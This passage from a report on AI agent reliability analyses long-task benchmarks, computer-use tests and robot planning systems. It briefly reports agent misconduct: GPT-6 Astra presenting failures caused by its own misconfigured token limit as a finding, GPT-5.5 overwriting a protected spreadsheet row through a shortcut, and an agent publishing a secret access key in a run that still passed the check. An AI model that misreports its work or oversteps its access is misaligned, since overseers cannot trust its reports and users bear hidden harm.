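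Keeping earlier work can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five agents on series of research tasks, with and without a reset after each task. On average, all five found useful solutions sooner without resets, though the benefit varied widely between models and kinds of task. With resets, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best of the five agents, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained so much from keeping its earlier work that it nearly caught up with them.

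Whether a reset helps seems to depend on what the agent would otherwise carry over. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, researchers reset the environment once during each task. Agents that had done badly without a reset did better with one, and those that had done well did worse. Some of this would happen even if resets had no effect, because unusually good or bad runs tend to be followed by more typical ones. Still, the result fits the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, in which models did well with a correct history and poorly with a faulty one.

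The agents in *LongDS-Bench* also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than at the start. They relied more on what they had already built and checked it less, so an early error could affect more of the later work.

### Time horizons

Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, seem to contradict this picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and defined a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent runs. Sinha and colleagues note that the horizons of leading models in that study doubled every seven months.

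AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (January 2026) cites a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported further rapid progress by public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

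Even a model with a long horizon fails half of the tasks of that length. Suppose, for example, that a model's horizon is 27 hours. If failures were equally likely in every hour of work, the compounding formula would give these lengths for higher success rates:

| Success rate needed | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

Real tasks don't become harder in such a regular way, so the table is only a rough guide. But it shows how an agent that can do more than a day's work may still be unsuitable for a one-hour job that has to be right almost every time.

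### Work that has to meet an employer's standard

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the requirements they set for employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or returned every one of these pieces.

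An early error can spoil a whole project. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for the models under test too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Nothing in the environment indicated that the limit was wrong, and even a flawless later analysis would not have made the conclusion true.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees. The test covers only one organisation's work and is harder than that work as a whole. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

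METR's and Epoch's results are compatible because they apply different standards to different kinds of work. METR's headline figure requires success half the time, and a program can usually check the answers to its tasks. An agent can often run similar checks as it works, such as testing its code, and repair many of its mistakes. In the formula, an agent with *r* = 0.99 that repairs 90% of its errors completes 693 steps half the time. If it repairs only 20%, as it might when working on a research plan or a graphic, it completes 86 steps half the time.

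Other results from METR fit this explanation. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement.

Errors also compound across the requirements that a finished piece of work has to meet. Suppose a report has ten independent requirements. A model that meets each one 65% of the time produces an acceptable report about once in 74 attempts. Raising the rate per requirement to 90% makes 35% of its reports acceptable, and raising it to 99% makes 90% of them acceptable. An agent can therefore make most of its improvement while its employer still rejects nearly all its work. The last few percentage points can then make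 the task worth handing over, as happened with Epoch's basic charts.

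## Reliability on computer screens and in games

When using a screen, mouse and keyboard, the best agents now complete short tasks more often than the people researchers tested, but they still leave many long tasks unfinished.

### What changes when the agent sees pixels

After a click, the agent gets only the next screenshot and has to work out what changed, whereas a tool call returns a short text such as "hotel.pdf attached to line 3". The screenshot doesn't show the rest of a long form or other browser tabs, so the agent has to remember more.

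Each action on a screen also achieves less than a tool call. Attaching a receipt takes one tool call but may take separate clicks on a button, a folder, a file and a confirmation. Models have become better at finding the right spot to click. According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, hits on the difficult targets in ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.7% for Astra without tools, though Astra still misses about one target in 14.

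Finally, the screen can change while the model is reasoning. A menu may open or an advertisement may move between the screenshot and the click.

### OSWorld

OSWorld is a benchmark of tasks on a real desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet. A program checks the state of the computer at the end of each task. When OSWorld appeared in 2024, the agents its developers tested completed between 0.99% and 12.24% of the tasks. The human reference score is 72.4%, according to *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how fast such agents work.

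XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, checked the tasks in four rounds before release, but outside institutions still reported about 300 problems. For example, some websites had begun to block automated visitors. In July 2025 the lab published a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on it by June 2026. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2%.

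These scores only partly measure how well agents use a screen. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks require only a terminal, and that in another 30% agents can replace much of the intended mouse work with commands and scripts. It also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. If that is still true of the current version, faulty tasks could account for most of the 16.5% that Opus 4.8 failed, and small differences between the best agents' scores are weak evidence that one is better than another.

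The tasks are also short, typically taking a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, but agents still sometimes make mistakes. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and had language models judge whether agents reached each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Common errors included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

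### Workflows that take hours

*OSWORLD 2.0*, the June 2026 benchmark that includes the travel claim, has 108 workflows. A skilled person takes a median of 1.6 hours to complete one, about 48 times as long as a task in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow. The developers built their own copies of 31 web services, including email and banking, so that every run starts from the same state.

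Each workflow has about 27 checkpoints. Programs check most of them, and a language model judges the rest, which make up 11.5% of the total score. Binary completion is the share of workflows in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. The table shows results with a limit of 500 steps.

| Model | Actions per step | Binary completion (%) | Partial score (%) | Cost per task |
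|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6 | 54.8 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2 | 48.9 | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0 | 49.5 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3 | 41.5 | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6 | 22.3 | $2 |

Opus 4.8 completed about a fifth of the workflows, and its average on the others works out to 43% of checkpoints. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would almost never have passed all 27. Its errors evidently cluster, either because one early mistake causes it to fail many checkpoints or because some workflows are much easier than others.

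Longer workflows were much harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed any that take longer. GPT-5.5 did about equally well with step limits of 150, 300 and 500.

The time people need for a task predicts its difficulty for agents less well here than in METR's software tasks. Of the workflows that people finish within half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents and 11% were easy. Some of these workflows require quick reactions or a close look at a picture, which agents do badly when they work from occasional screenshots.

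### What goes wrong

The developers read the agents' runs and concluded that most failures did not come from an inability to click or write code. The table matches some of their examples to the parts of an agent.

| Task | What the agent did | Part that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders | Kept applying a rule after a chat message had replaced it | Memory: it didn't update its record of the rules |
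| Visa application | Submitted the form without missing financial evidence instead of asking the user | Planning: it had no step for missing information |
| Hotel booking | Clicked where a moving pop-up had been | Action: the click came too late |
| Engineering drawing | Built a plausible bracket with the wrong geometry | Action, and a plan without exact checks |
| Travel claim | Collected most of the evidence but submitted wrong allowances and attachments | Memory: exact details got lost along the way |

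Agents scored lowest when they had to find information missing from the instructions, keep track of many items, choose between conflicting sources or notice changes during the task. All four depend on an accurate record of the task. Many agents kept that record only in their reasoning, so they could lose an early detail before they needed it. Keeping a record outside the reasoning, as LongHorizon-Harness does, may help, since Opus 4.7 completed more of these tasks with that design than without it.

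The developers also classified what agents were doing in each stretch of five steps. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair combined. The agents left most workflows unfinished, so this low share probably doesn't mean they made few mistakes. In the travel claim, for example, the agent compared its entries with the bank charges but submitted the report without checking that every field and document was right.

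The two leading models failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the screen. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase.

Shortcuts can also cause harm the user never sees. In about a third of the 216 runs by these two models, the agent bypassed the visible interface. One agent published a software project as requested, including a file that contained a secret access key. That run would pass a check of whether the project had been published.

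### Scores since June 2026

In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. Because it is a partial score, comparing it with the 20.6% from June doesn't show that agents complete three times as many workflows. The score is from the benchmark's August release, v2026.08.08, and covers only the workflows that work without internet access. OpenAI also reported 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set.

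Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the November models' scores on a newer release, OSWorld 2.1. These are again partial scores on the offline set.

| Model | August release (%) | OSWorld 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 81.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 87.2 |
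| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. GPT-6 Astra's scores in the two columns differ by 6.9 points, the same as its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in the August release, so a difference between releases can be mistaken for an improvement between model generations. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 9.8 points on the same release, but comparing across columns would suggest a lead of 16.7. Anthropic's table does not include GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model.

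Neither page gives the share of workflows completed in full. Steel, a website that tracks published scores, lists a run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, in which Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the workflows and had a partial score of 68.3%. Steel also lists Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7%, with a partial score of 77.9%, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run. Agents clearly complete more workflows than they did in June. Fable 5.2 probably does better still, but we can't tell from its partial score how many workflows it finishes.

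### When the verdict is wrong

A low score can also come from a mistake in the benchmark. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models judged every run from its reasoning, actions and screenshots. People then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 others.

| Benchmark | Runs | Correct work rejected | Impossible task |
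|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, with a margin of error from about 10% to 22%). WebArena recorded a failure for an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. An OSWorld task about the battery level was impossible because the virtual computer had no battery information. AssistantBench relies on the open web, where agents encountered broken search engines and tests meant to block bots.

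The effect on a score depends on how often the agent fails. If a checker wrongly rejects a share *w* of the runs it marks as failures, and the recorded success rate is *s*, then

```
corrected success  =  s + (1 − s)·w
```

If 14% of rejected runs were in fact successful, as found for OSWorld, a recorded success rate of 20% becomes 31%, while 83.5% becomes only 85.8%. But this share, *w*, is probably higher for a strong agent, because it makes fewer real mistakes while the checker's faults remain.

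The audit covered only recorded failures, so it could not find runs that a benchmark had wrongly passed. Such runs did occur in the SecondChance experiments, where agents passed the official check with a duplicate payment still in place. The true success rate can therefore be higher or lower than the published one.

Dong and colleagues also looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each of the 122 genuine failures. Errors in planning and in checking results outnumbered errors in carrying out a step, such as clicking the wrong control. This agrees with the findings from OSWorld 2.0, though most of these tasks are much shorter. The misplaced clicks in OSWorld-Pro don't contradict this pattern, since an agent can often correct a wrong click and continue.

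### Speed

Aggarwal and colleagues ran agents on identical virtual machines and measured the time from the instruction until the agent stopped. They used 50 tasks from OSWorld and 52 from OSWorld 2.0, selected to rank agents in nearly the same order as the larger sets. Their scores include partial credit. The table shows the OSWorld results when they changed one setting at a time.

| Model | Change | Score (%) | Average time per task (seconds) |
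|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Low to medium reasoning effort | 33.6 → 57.6 | 492 → 268 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low to medium reasoning effort | 91.6 → 91.6 | 127 → 250 |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | One action per reply to several | 91.6 → 91.6 | 183 → 127 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | Normal to fast screen connection | 90.8 → – | 89.5 → 99.0 |

More reasoning made the older Gemini model faster because it needed fewer steps. At low effort, it repeated actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet with key combinations. The newer model already did well at low effort, so more reasoning only added time. On the harder tasks of OSWorld 2.0, however, more reasoning raised the newer model's score from 35.3% to 59.9%.

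The fast connection slowed the agent down for a different reason. An ordinary system takes two or three seconds to return a screenshot after an action, which usually gives the program time to respond. With the fast connection, the agent opened a "Save As" window and received a screenshot taken before the window appeared. It requested another one 5.8 seconds later. In principle, the agent could have waited a tenth of a second, but current models have not learned to time their actions at this speed.

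Agents with similar scores can differ greatly in time and cost. The open model Kimi K3 matched GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld but took 4.4 times as long. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Astra's best score in the same time and cost $0.11 a task, compared with Astra's $0.71.

On the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Astra at high effort scored 75.0% in about 15 minutes, at a cost of $7.39 a task. OpenAI's own simulation gave about 40 minutes for its score of 72.6%, so times depend heavily on the set-up. Both times are well below the median of 1.6 hours for a person. But at these scores many tasks remain incomplete, so the agent saves time only if someone can quickly find and fix what is missing.

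### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover by playing. The model receives each frame as text, so the games test exploration, memory and planning without requiring it to read pixels. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people needed.

GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores on it, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that created the benchmark. The harnesses behind them treat memory differently:

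- The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model has to decide what to write in its notes, and these carry forward through the game.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the history when it grows too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them. If it worked out at move 10 that a lever opened a door and didn't write this down, it might have to work it out again at move 11.

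The two settings concern memory, so they add no game moves or code tools. With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

For Astra, ARC Prize published scores at every level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Very high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
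| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two well-known scores come from different effort levels. At one level, the score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the other, it was 54.8% and 99.9%. The run at maximum effort cost about $17,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 with the standard harness. Reasoning effort affected the score a great deal with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Even with effort set to "none", when there should be little reasoning to keep, the adapter raised the score by 61 points, so better handling of the game's history probably explains much of that gain.

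Astra scores far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol even when both use the standard harness, at 62.7% against 7.8%. OpenAI's launch table shows a larger gap, 99.9% against 7.8%, but only Sol's score there comes from the standard harness. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. Codex also retains reasoning and manages long histories, so someone who uses Astra there can expect memory more like the adapter's.

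With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and took each level's baseline from those who completed it. Astra's notes in the games were short and precise. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

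ARC Prize tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. The people in the baseline had no such tools, so comparing this run with theirs isn't fair.

The games have fixed rules, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so an agent that has understood a level can plan the rest of it with confidence. Office work is less predictable. In the travel claim, for example, an email can change the right answer after the agent has worked it out.

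## Reliability of robots that plan with language models

A robot needs memory, planning and feedback as much as a screen agent does, but it also has to move objects that can slip, break or disappear from view. In a 2026 competition set in simulated houses, the system that placed second completed 41% of its household tasks.

### A planner and a controller

As Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Butter-Bench*, advanced robots usually divide the work between two models. The planner is a language model that also processes images. It splits the goal into steps, monitors the robot and determines when each step is complete. The controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a faster network that turns camera images and a short instruction into movements. SayCan's planner had to choose from a fixed list of skills, but a planner paired with a VLA can give instructions in ordinary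 language.

```
ℓ                  ~  planner( · | g, oₜ, history)
(aₜ, …, aₜ₊H₋₁)    ~  VLA( · | ℓ, oₜ, qₜ)
```

The planner reads the goal *g*, the latest camera images *o* and a record of the run so far, and writes an instruction ℓ. The VLA uses this instruction, the images and the robot's joint positions *q* to predict a chunk of *H* movements. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk and takes new images, and the VLA predicts again. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, a chunk has 50 movements, and the robot makes at most 32 of them before a new prediction replaces the rest.

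*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Google DeepMind's robotics team, 2025) gives the example of packing a suitcase for a trip to London. With the user's permission, the planner first checks the itinerary and the weather forecast to decide which clothes to pack. The table shows what happens next. The rate in the last row comes from a different system, which He, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*.

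| Level | Example | How long it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the planner | "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" | The whole task |
| Planner's instruction to the controller | "Pack the rain jacket into the luggage" | Until the planner judges the step complete |
| Controller's own subdivision | "Pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" | A few seconds |
| Controller's reasoning about motion | "Move the gripper to the left" | One short motion |
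| Commands to the motors | A list of numbers for joints and grippers | A fifteenth of a second |

The controller from He and colleagues predicts 32 commands at a time, enough for about two seconds of movement, while the planner may issue a single instruction for a whole garment.

The planner calls the VLA as a tool, much as an agent that files expenses calls `attach_file`. But the VLA call takes time to carry out, and the result arrives as video. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planner released in July 2026, can reason about the next step while the robot is still moving.

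### What the physical world adds

After a robot puts a mug on a shelf, its planner has to judge from new images alone whether the mug is where it should be. Hansen and Xu (2026) call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest problems in robotics in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. In one of Google's own tests, its planner had to place each frame of task videos in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, more often than the other models in the comparison. But a planner that is often wrong about progress may move on too early or repeat a finished step.

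The same planner was better at identifying when a particular event occurs, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3% accurate, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If the coffee flows at 50 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 48 millilitres to the cup.

Slow reasoning also causes problems for robots because the scene can change while the model is thinking. A jug keeps pouring, for example, whereas a form on a screen usually stays the same. When Google DeepMind tested success detection in 2025, it gave the models five images a second and scored each image by the latest available answer. Slow models were often judging a scene that had already changed.

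The cameras also show only part of the scene. In one of DeepMind's examples, a robot has to move a pack of biscuits from a basket to a shelf, and no single camera view is enough to tell whether it has succeeded. Two stages of a task can also look the same, as when a cupboard is closed both before and after the robot puts the plates away. The controller built by He and colleagues therefore receives images from the past two seconds and an estimate of which of the task's 5 to 15 stages the robot has reached. The images help the controller track recent movements, but only the estimate can help if the robot closed the cupboard a minute ago.

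Contact is hard to judge from images. An object between the gripper's fingers may not be firmly held, and *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* recommends tracking whether it moves with the hand. In one of the study's tasks, the robot places a coffee filter on a cup so that a support ring rests on the rim. If one edge of the ring slips below the rim, pushing down can wedge the ring or knock the cup, so the robot has to lift the ring, align it again and lower it.

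A completed step can also block the next one. The robot may pick up an object securely but at an angle that prevents it from putting the object down in the right place. In a simulator, researchers can restore an earlier state and try again, but they can't undo physical damage such as a broken glass. The planner therefore also has to detect when to stop. According to Hansen and Xu, ER 2 halted a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

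### Testing one ability at a time

A robot's success rate at clearing dishes doesn't show whether it failed because it misunderstood the request or because it dropped a plate. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) separates four abilities that a planner needs. The table shows how each one applies to a request to put a dirty mug in the dishwasher.

| Ability | What the model has to work out | Example of an error |
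|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | Which conditions must hold at the end | It leaves out that the mug should be inside the dishwasher, not on top |
| Subgoal decomposition | Which intermediate states lead there | It has no stage at which the dishwasher is open |
| Action sequencing | Which actions to take, in what order | It puts the mug in before picking it up |
| Transition modelling | What each action requires and changes | It assumes that the gripper can open the door while holding the mug |

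A model can do well on one of these abilities and badly on another. For example, it may list the right final conditions but choose an order of actions that no robot could carry out. The last ability corresponds to the preconditions and effects in a PDDL file, so a classical planner could use the model's answers if they were correct.

*EmbodiedBench* (2025) adds vision. It compared 19 models on 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments, ranging from household jobs made up of whole actions to navigation and manipulation in small movements. Separate sets of tasks test abilities such as common sense, complex instructions, spatial awareness, visual perception and long-term planning. Both benchmarks are still useful for locating a planner's mistakes, but their original scores are out of date because they cover models from 2024 and early 2025.

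### Household tasks in simulated houses

The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests complete robot systems in simulated houses. A two-armed robot has to move between rooms and handle several objects to complete jobs such as boxing books. Its software receives only what the robot's own cameras, depth sensors and joint sensors would provide.

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes the challenge's Q-score as the share of goal conditions that the robot meets, with full credit for a complete success. For example, a robot that puts four of five required books in a box might score 0.8 without completing the task.

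| System | Test | Q-score | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 1st place in 2025 | Official private test, 50 tasks | 0.260 | – |
| Openpi Comet, 2nd place in 2025 | Official private test, 50 tasks | 0.251 | – |
| He and colleagues, 2nd place in 2026 | Official private test, 100 tasks, 20 versions of each | 0.615 | 41.2 |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* | Developers' own test, 100 tasks, 10 versions of each | 0.641 | 45.4 |
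| GPT-6 Astra with notes from demonstrations | Developers' own test, 100 tasks, 1 version of each | – | 37 |

Scores more than doubled in a year, even though the 2026 challenge had seven houses instead of three and allowed only one and a half times as long as people needed, instead of twice as long. The tasks also changed, and people's demonstrations of them were slightly shorter, so the two years aren't strictly comparable.

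When He and colleagues' robot failed a task, it left about two thirds of the conditions unmet on average. Its overall Q-score of 0.615 is higher because it includes the 41.2% of tasks that the robot completed, which each count as 1. The average over the failed tasks was (0.615 − 0.412) / 0.588, or about 0.35.

The unofficial results in the table call for some caution because they may differ from official scores. He et al. measured 0.613 in their own tests, almost the same as the official score. But *Openpi Comet* (2025) reports 0.345 on validation tasks for the 2025 runner-up, well above its official 0.251, although the two figures may come from different versions of the system.

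All of the top entries were trained extensively on the tasks. The organisers supplied 200 human demonstrations of each task, and He and colleagues trained their controller on all 20,000. The results show how reliably a robot performs learned tasks in new arrangements, but provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

Familiarity with the tasks may also explain why a planner added so little. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* compared its trained controllers with a complete system in which a language model monitored the work, diagnosed failures and suggested corrections. The complete system finished 45.4% of the tasks, while the controllers alone finished 40.6%. The controllers had already learned the order of the steps from demonstrations, so the language model was mainly useful after something went wrong.

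GPT-6 Astra came surprisingly close to the trained systems in an agent by SenseNova, which He and colleagues describe. Astra controlled the robot using knowledge that the developers had extracted from demonstrations. It scored 37%, with a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points because it had one attempt per task, so it may be as good as the specialised systems or clearly worse. It was also extremely slow, as preparation and execution together took over 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per task, while people's demonstrations lasted about six minutes. The official challenge requires a minimum speed, and He and colleagues give this as their reason for not using such an agent.

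### Reasoning before movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can write a chain of thought before it acts. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Google DeepMind tested one VLA on real robots with this reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning brought what the team calls a sizeable improvement on tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour. The improvement was in a progress score, which gives partial credit. In one short task, a robot that picked up a cube but failed to put it in a bag scored 0.3.

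According to the team, reasoning splits a difficult translation into two easier ones. The model first turns "sort the clothes" into a small step in words, such as moving the gripper closer to the clothes, and then turns that step into motor commands. The first translation uses what the model has learned about language and images, and the second needs only a simple link between words and motion.

Reasoning also helped the robot respond to accidents. In one run, a humanoid was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The robot's next written thought was to pick up the bottle with its left hand. The team adds that such thoughts let people see what the robot is about to do, but it gives examples rather than a measurement of how often the thoughts match the movements.

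A controller that reasons still needs a planner to do well on longer tasks. DeepMind tested three setups on eight tasks, including sorting rubbish by local rules and restoring a desk to an earlier state. Some tasks required a web search, and one had nine steps. The controller alone, with reasoning on, made at most 44% progress on any task. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as its planner, the system often made close to 80% progress.

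ER stands for embodied reasoning, which *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines as relating objects and spatial concepts to the real world and using the result to control a robot. To test whether special training in embodied reasoning mattered, the team also used the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the planner and sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause of failure (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
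|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5 | 9 |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6 | 4 |
| Controller couldn't carry out the step | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 44.5 | 22 |

With the general-purpose planner, planning caused more than half of the failures. Special training removed most of these, and planning and movement then failed equally often. Movement failures also became less common, perhaps because the controller, which was unchanged, received clearer instructions.

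The planner made a much bigger difference in these tests than in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. The tasks required information the controller hadn't been trained on, such as which foods are safe for someone with a nut allergy. A planner probably helps most when the robot has to work out what to do, and least when it has seen the whole task many times. DeepMind ran these tests itself on its own tasks, and both planners date from 2025.

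### New homes and factory lines

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tested its controller π0.5 in homes that were not in the training data. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports that a wheeled robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms there, in tasks that lasted 10 to 15 minutes. This was important evidence that a vision-language-action model (VLA) can work in unfamiliar rooms, but it came from the developer and does not show that such a robot usually succeeds in a new home. Physical Intelligence has since published a successor, π0.7, which *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) cites.

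A competing developer found π0.5 much less reliable. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* tested it on 12 tabletop tasks, such as storing objects and preparing food, with 20 trials each. π0.5 succeeded in 26.7% of the 240 trials, compared with 57.9% for the study's own controller. Neither had help from a planner. There were enough trials to make the gap convincing for this set-up, but the results for π0.5 depend on how well the competing developer adapted it to the robot.

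The same study tested recovery while a real robot made pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes per run, focusing on two steps in handling the filter. A controller that simply tried again after a failure completed 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Adding a small trained component that used the history of the failed attempt to adjust the next movement raised those figures to 94 and 82. Deciding to retry was evidently easier than correcting the movement, since a controller given nearly the same scene tends to make nearly the same mistake. The component was developed for this kind of recovery, so the figures don't show how the robot would handle an unfamiliar accident.

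In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid's whole body. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that its dexterity still lagged. In November, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model.

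DeepMind tested this model on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30 to 100% higher than before, depending on the kind of task. These are relative gains, so a rise from 40% to 80% counts as 100%. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives figures for single tasks:

| Task | Earlier model (%) | Gemini Robotics 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0 | 93 |
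| Take a cup off a hook and put it on the table | 29 | 75 |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0 | 52 |

The robot improved greatly at sweeping but still failed almost half the time, so someone would have to check the floor after every attempt.

The best-known result comes from a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes how humanoid robots from Apptronik picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers. An embodied reasoning model followed the overall workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. DeepMind reported a 96% success rate.

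It is hard to judge how reliable this number is. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the speed of the production line. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to over 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 trials, the range would be only about 95% to 97%.

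The meaning of the 96% also depends on what counts as one success. If it refers to single brackets and errors are independent, the robot would sort a whole set of ten correctly about two thirds of the time. If it refers to whole sets, the robot is far more reliable. Either way, sorting a known kind of part into known containers is a much narrower job than housework, and a robot can reach such a rate most easily on narrow jobs.

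### Tests by outside organisations

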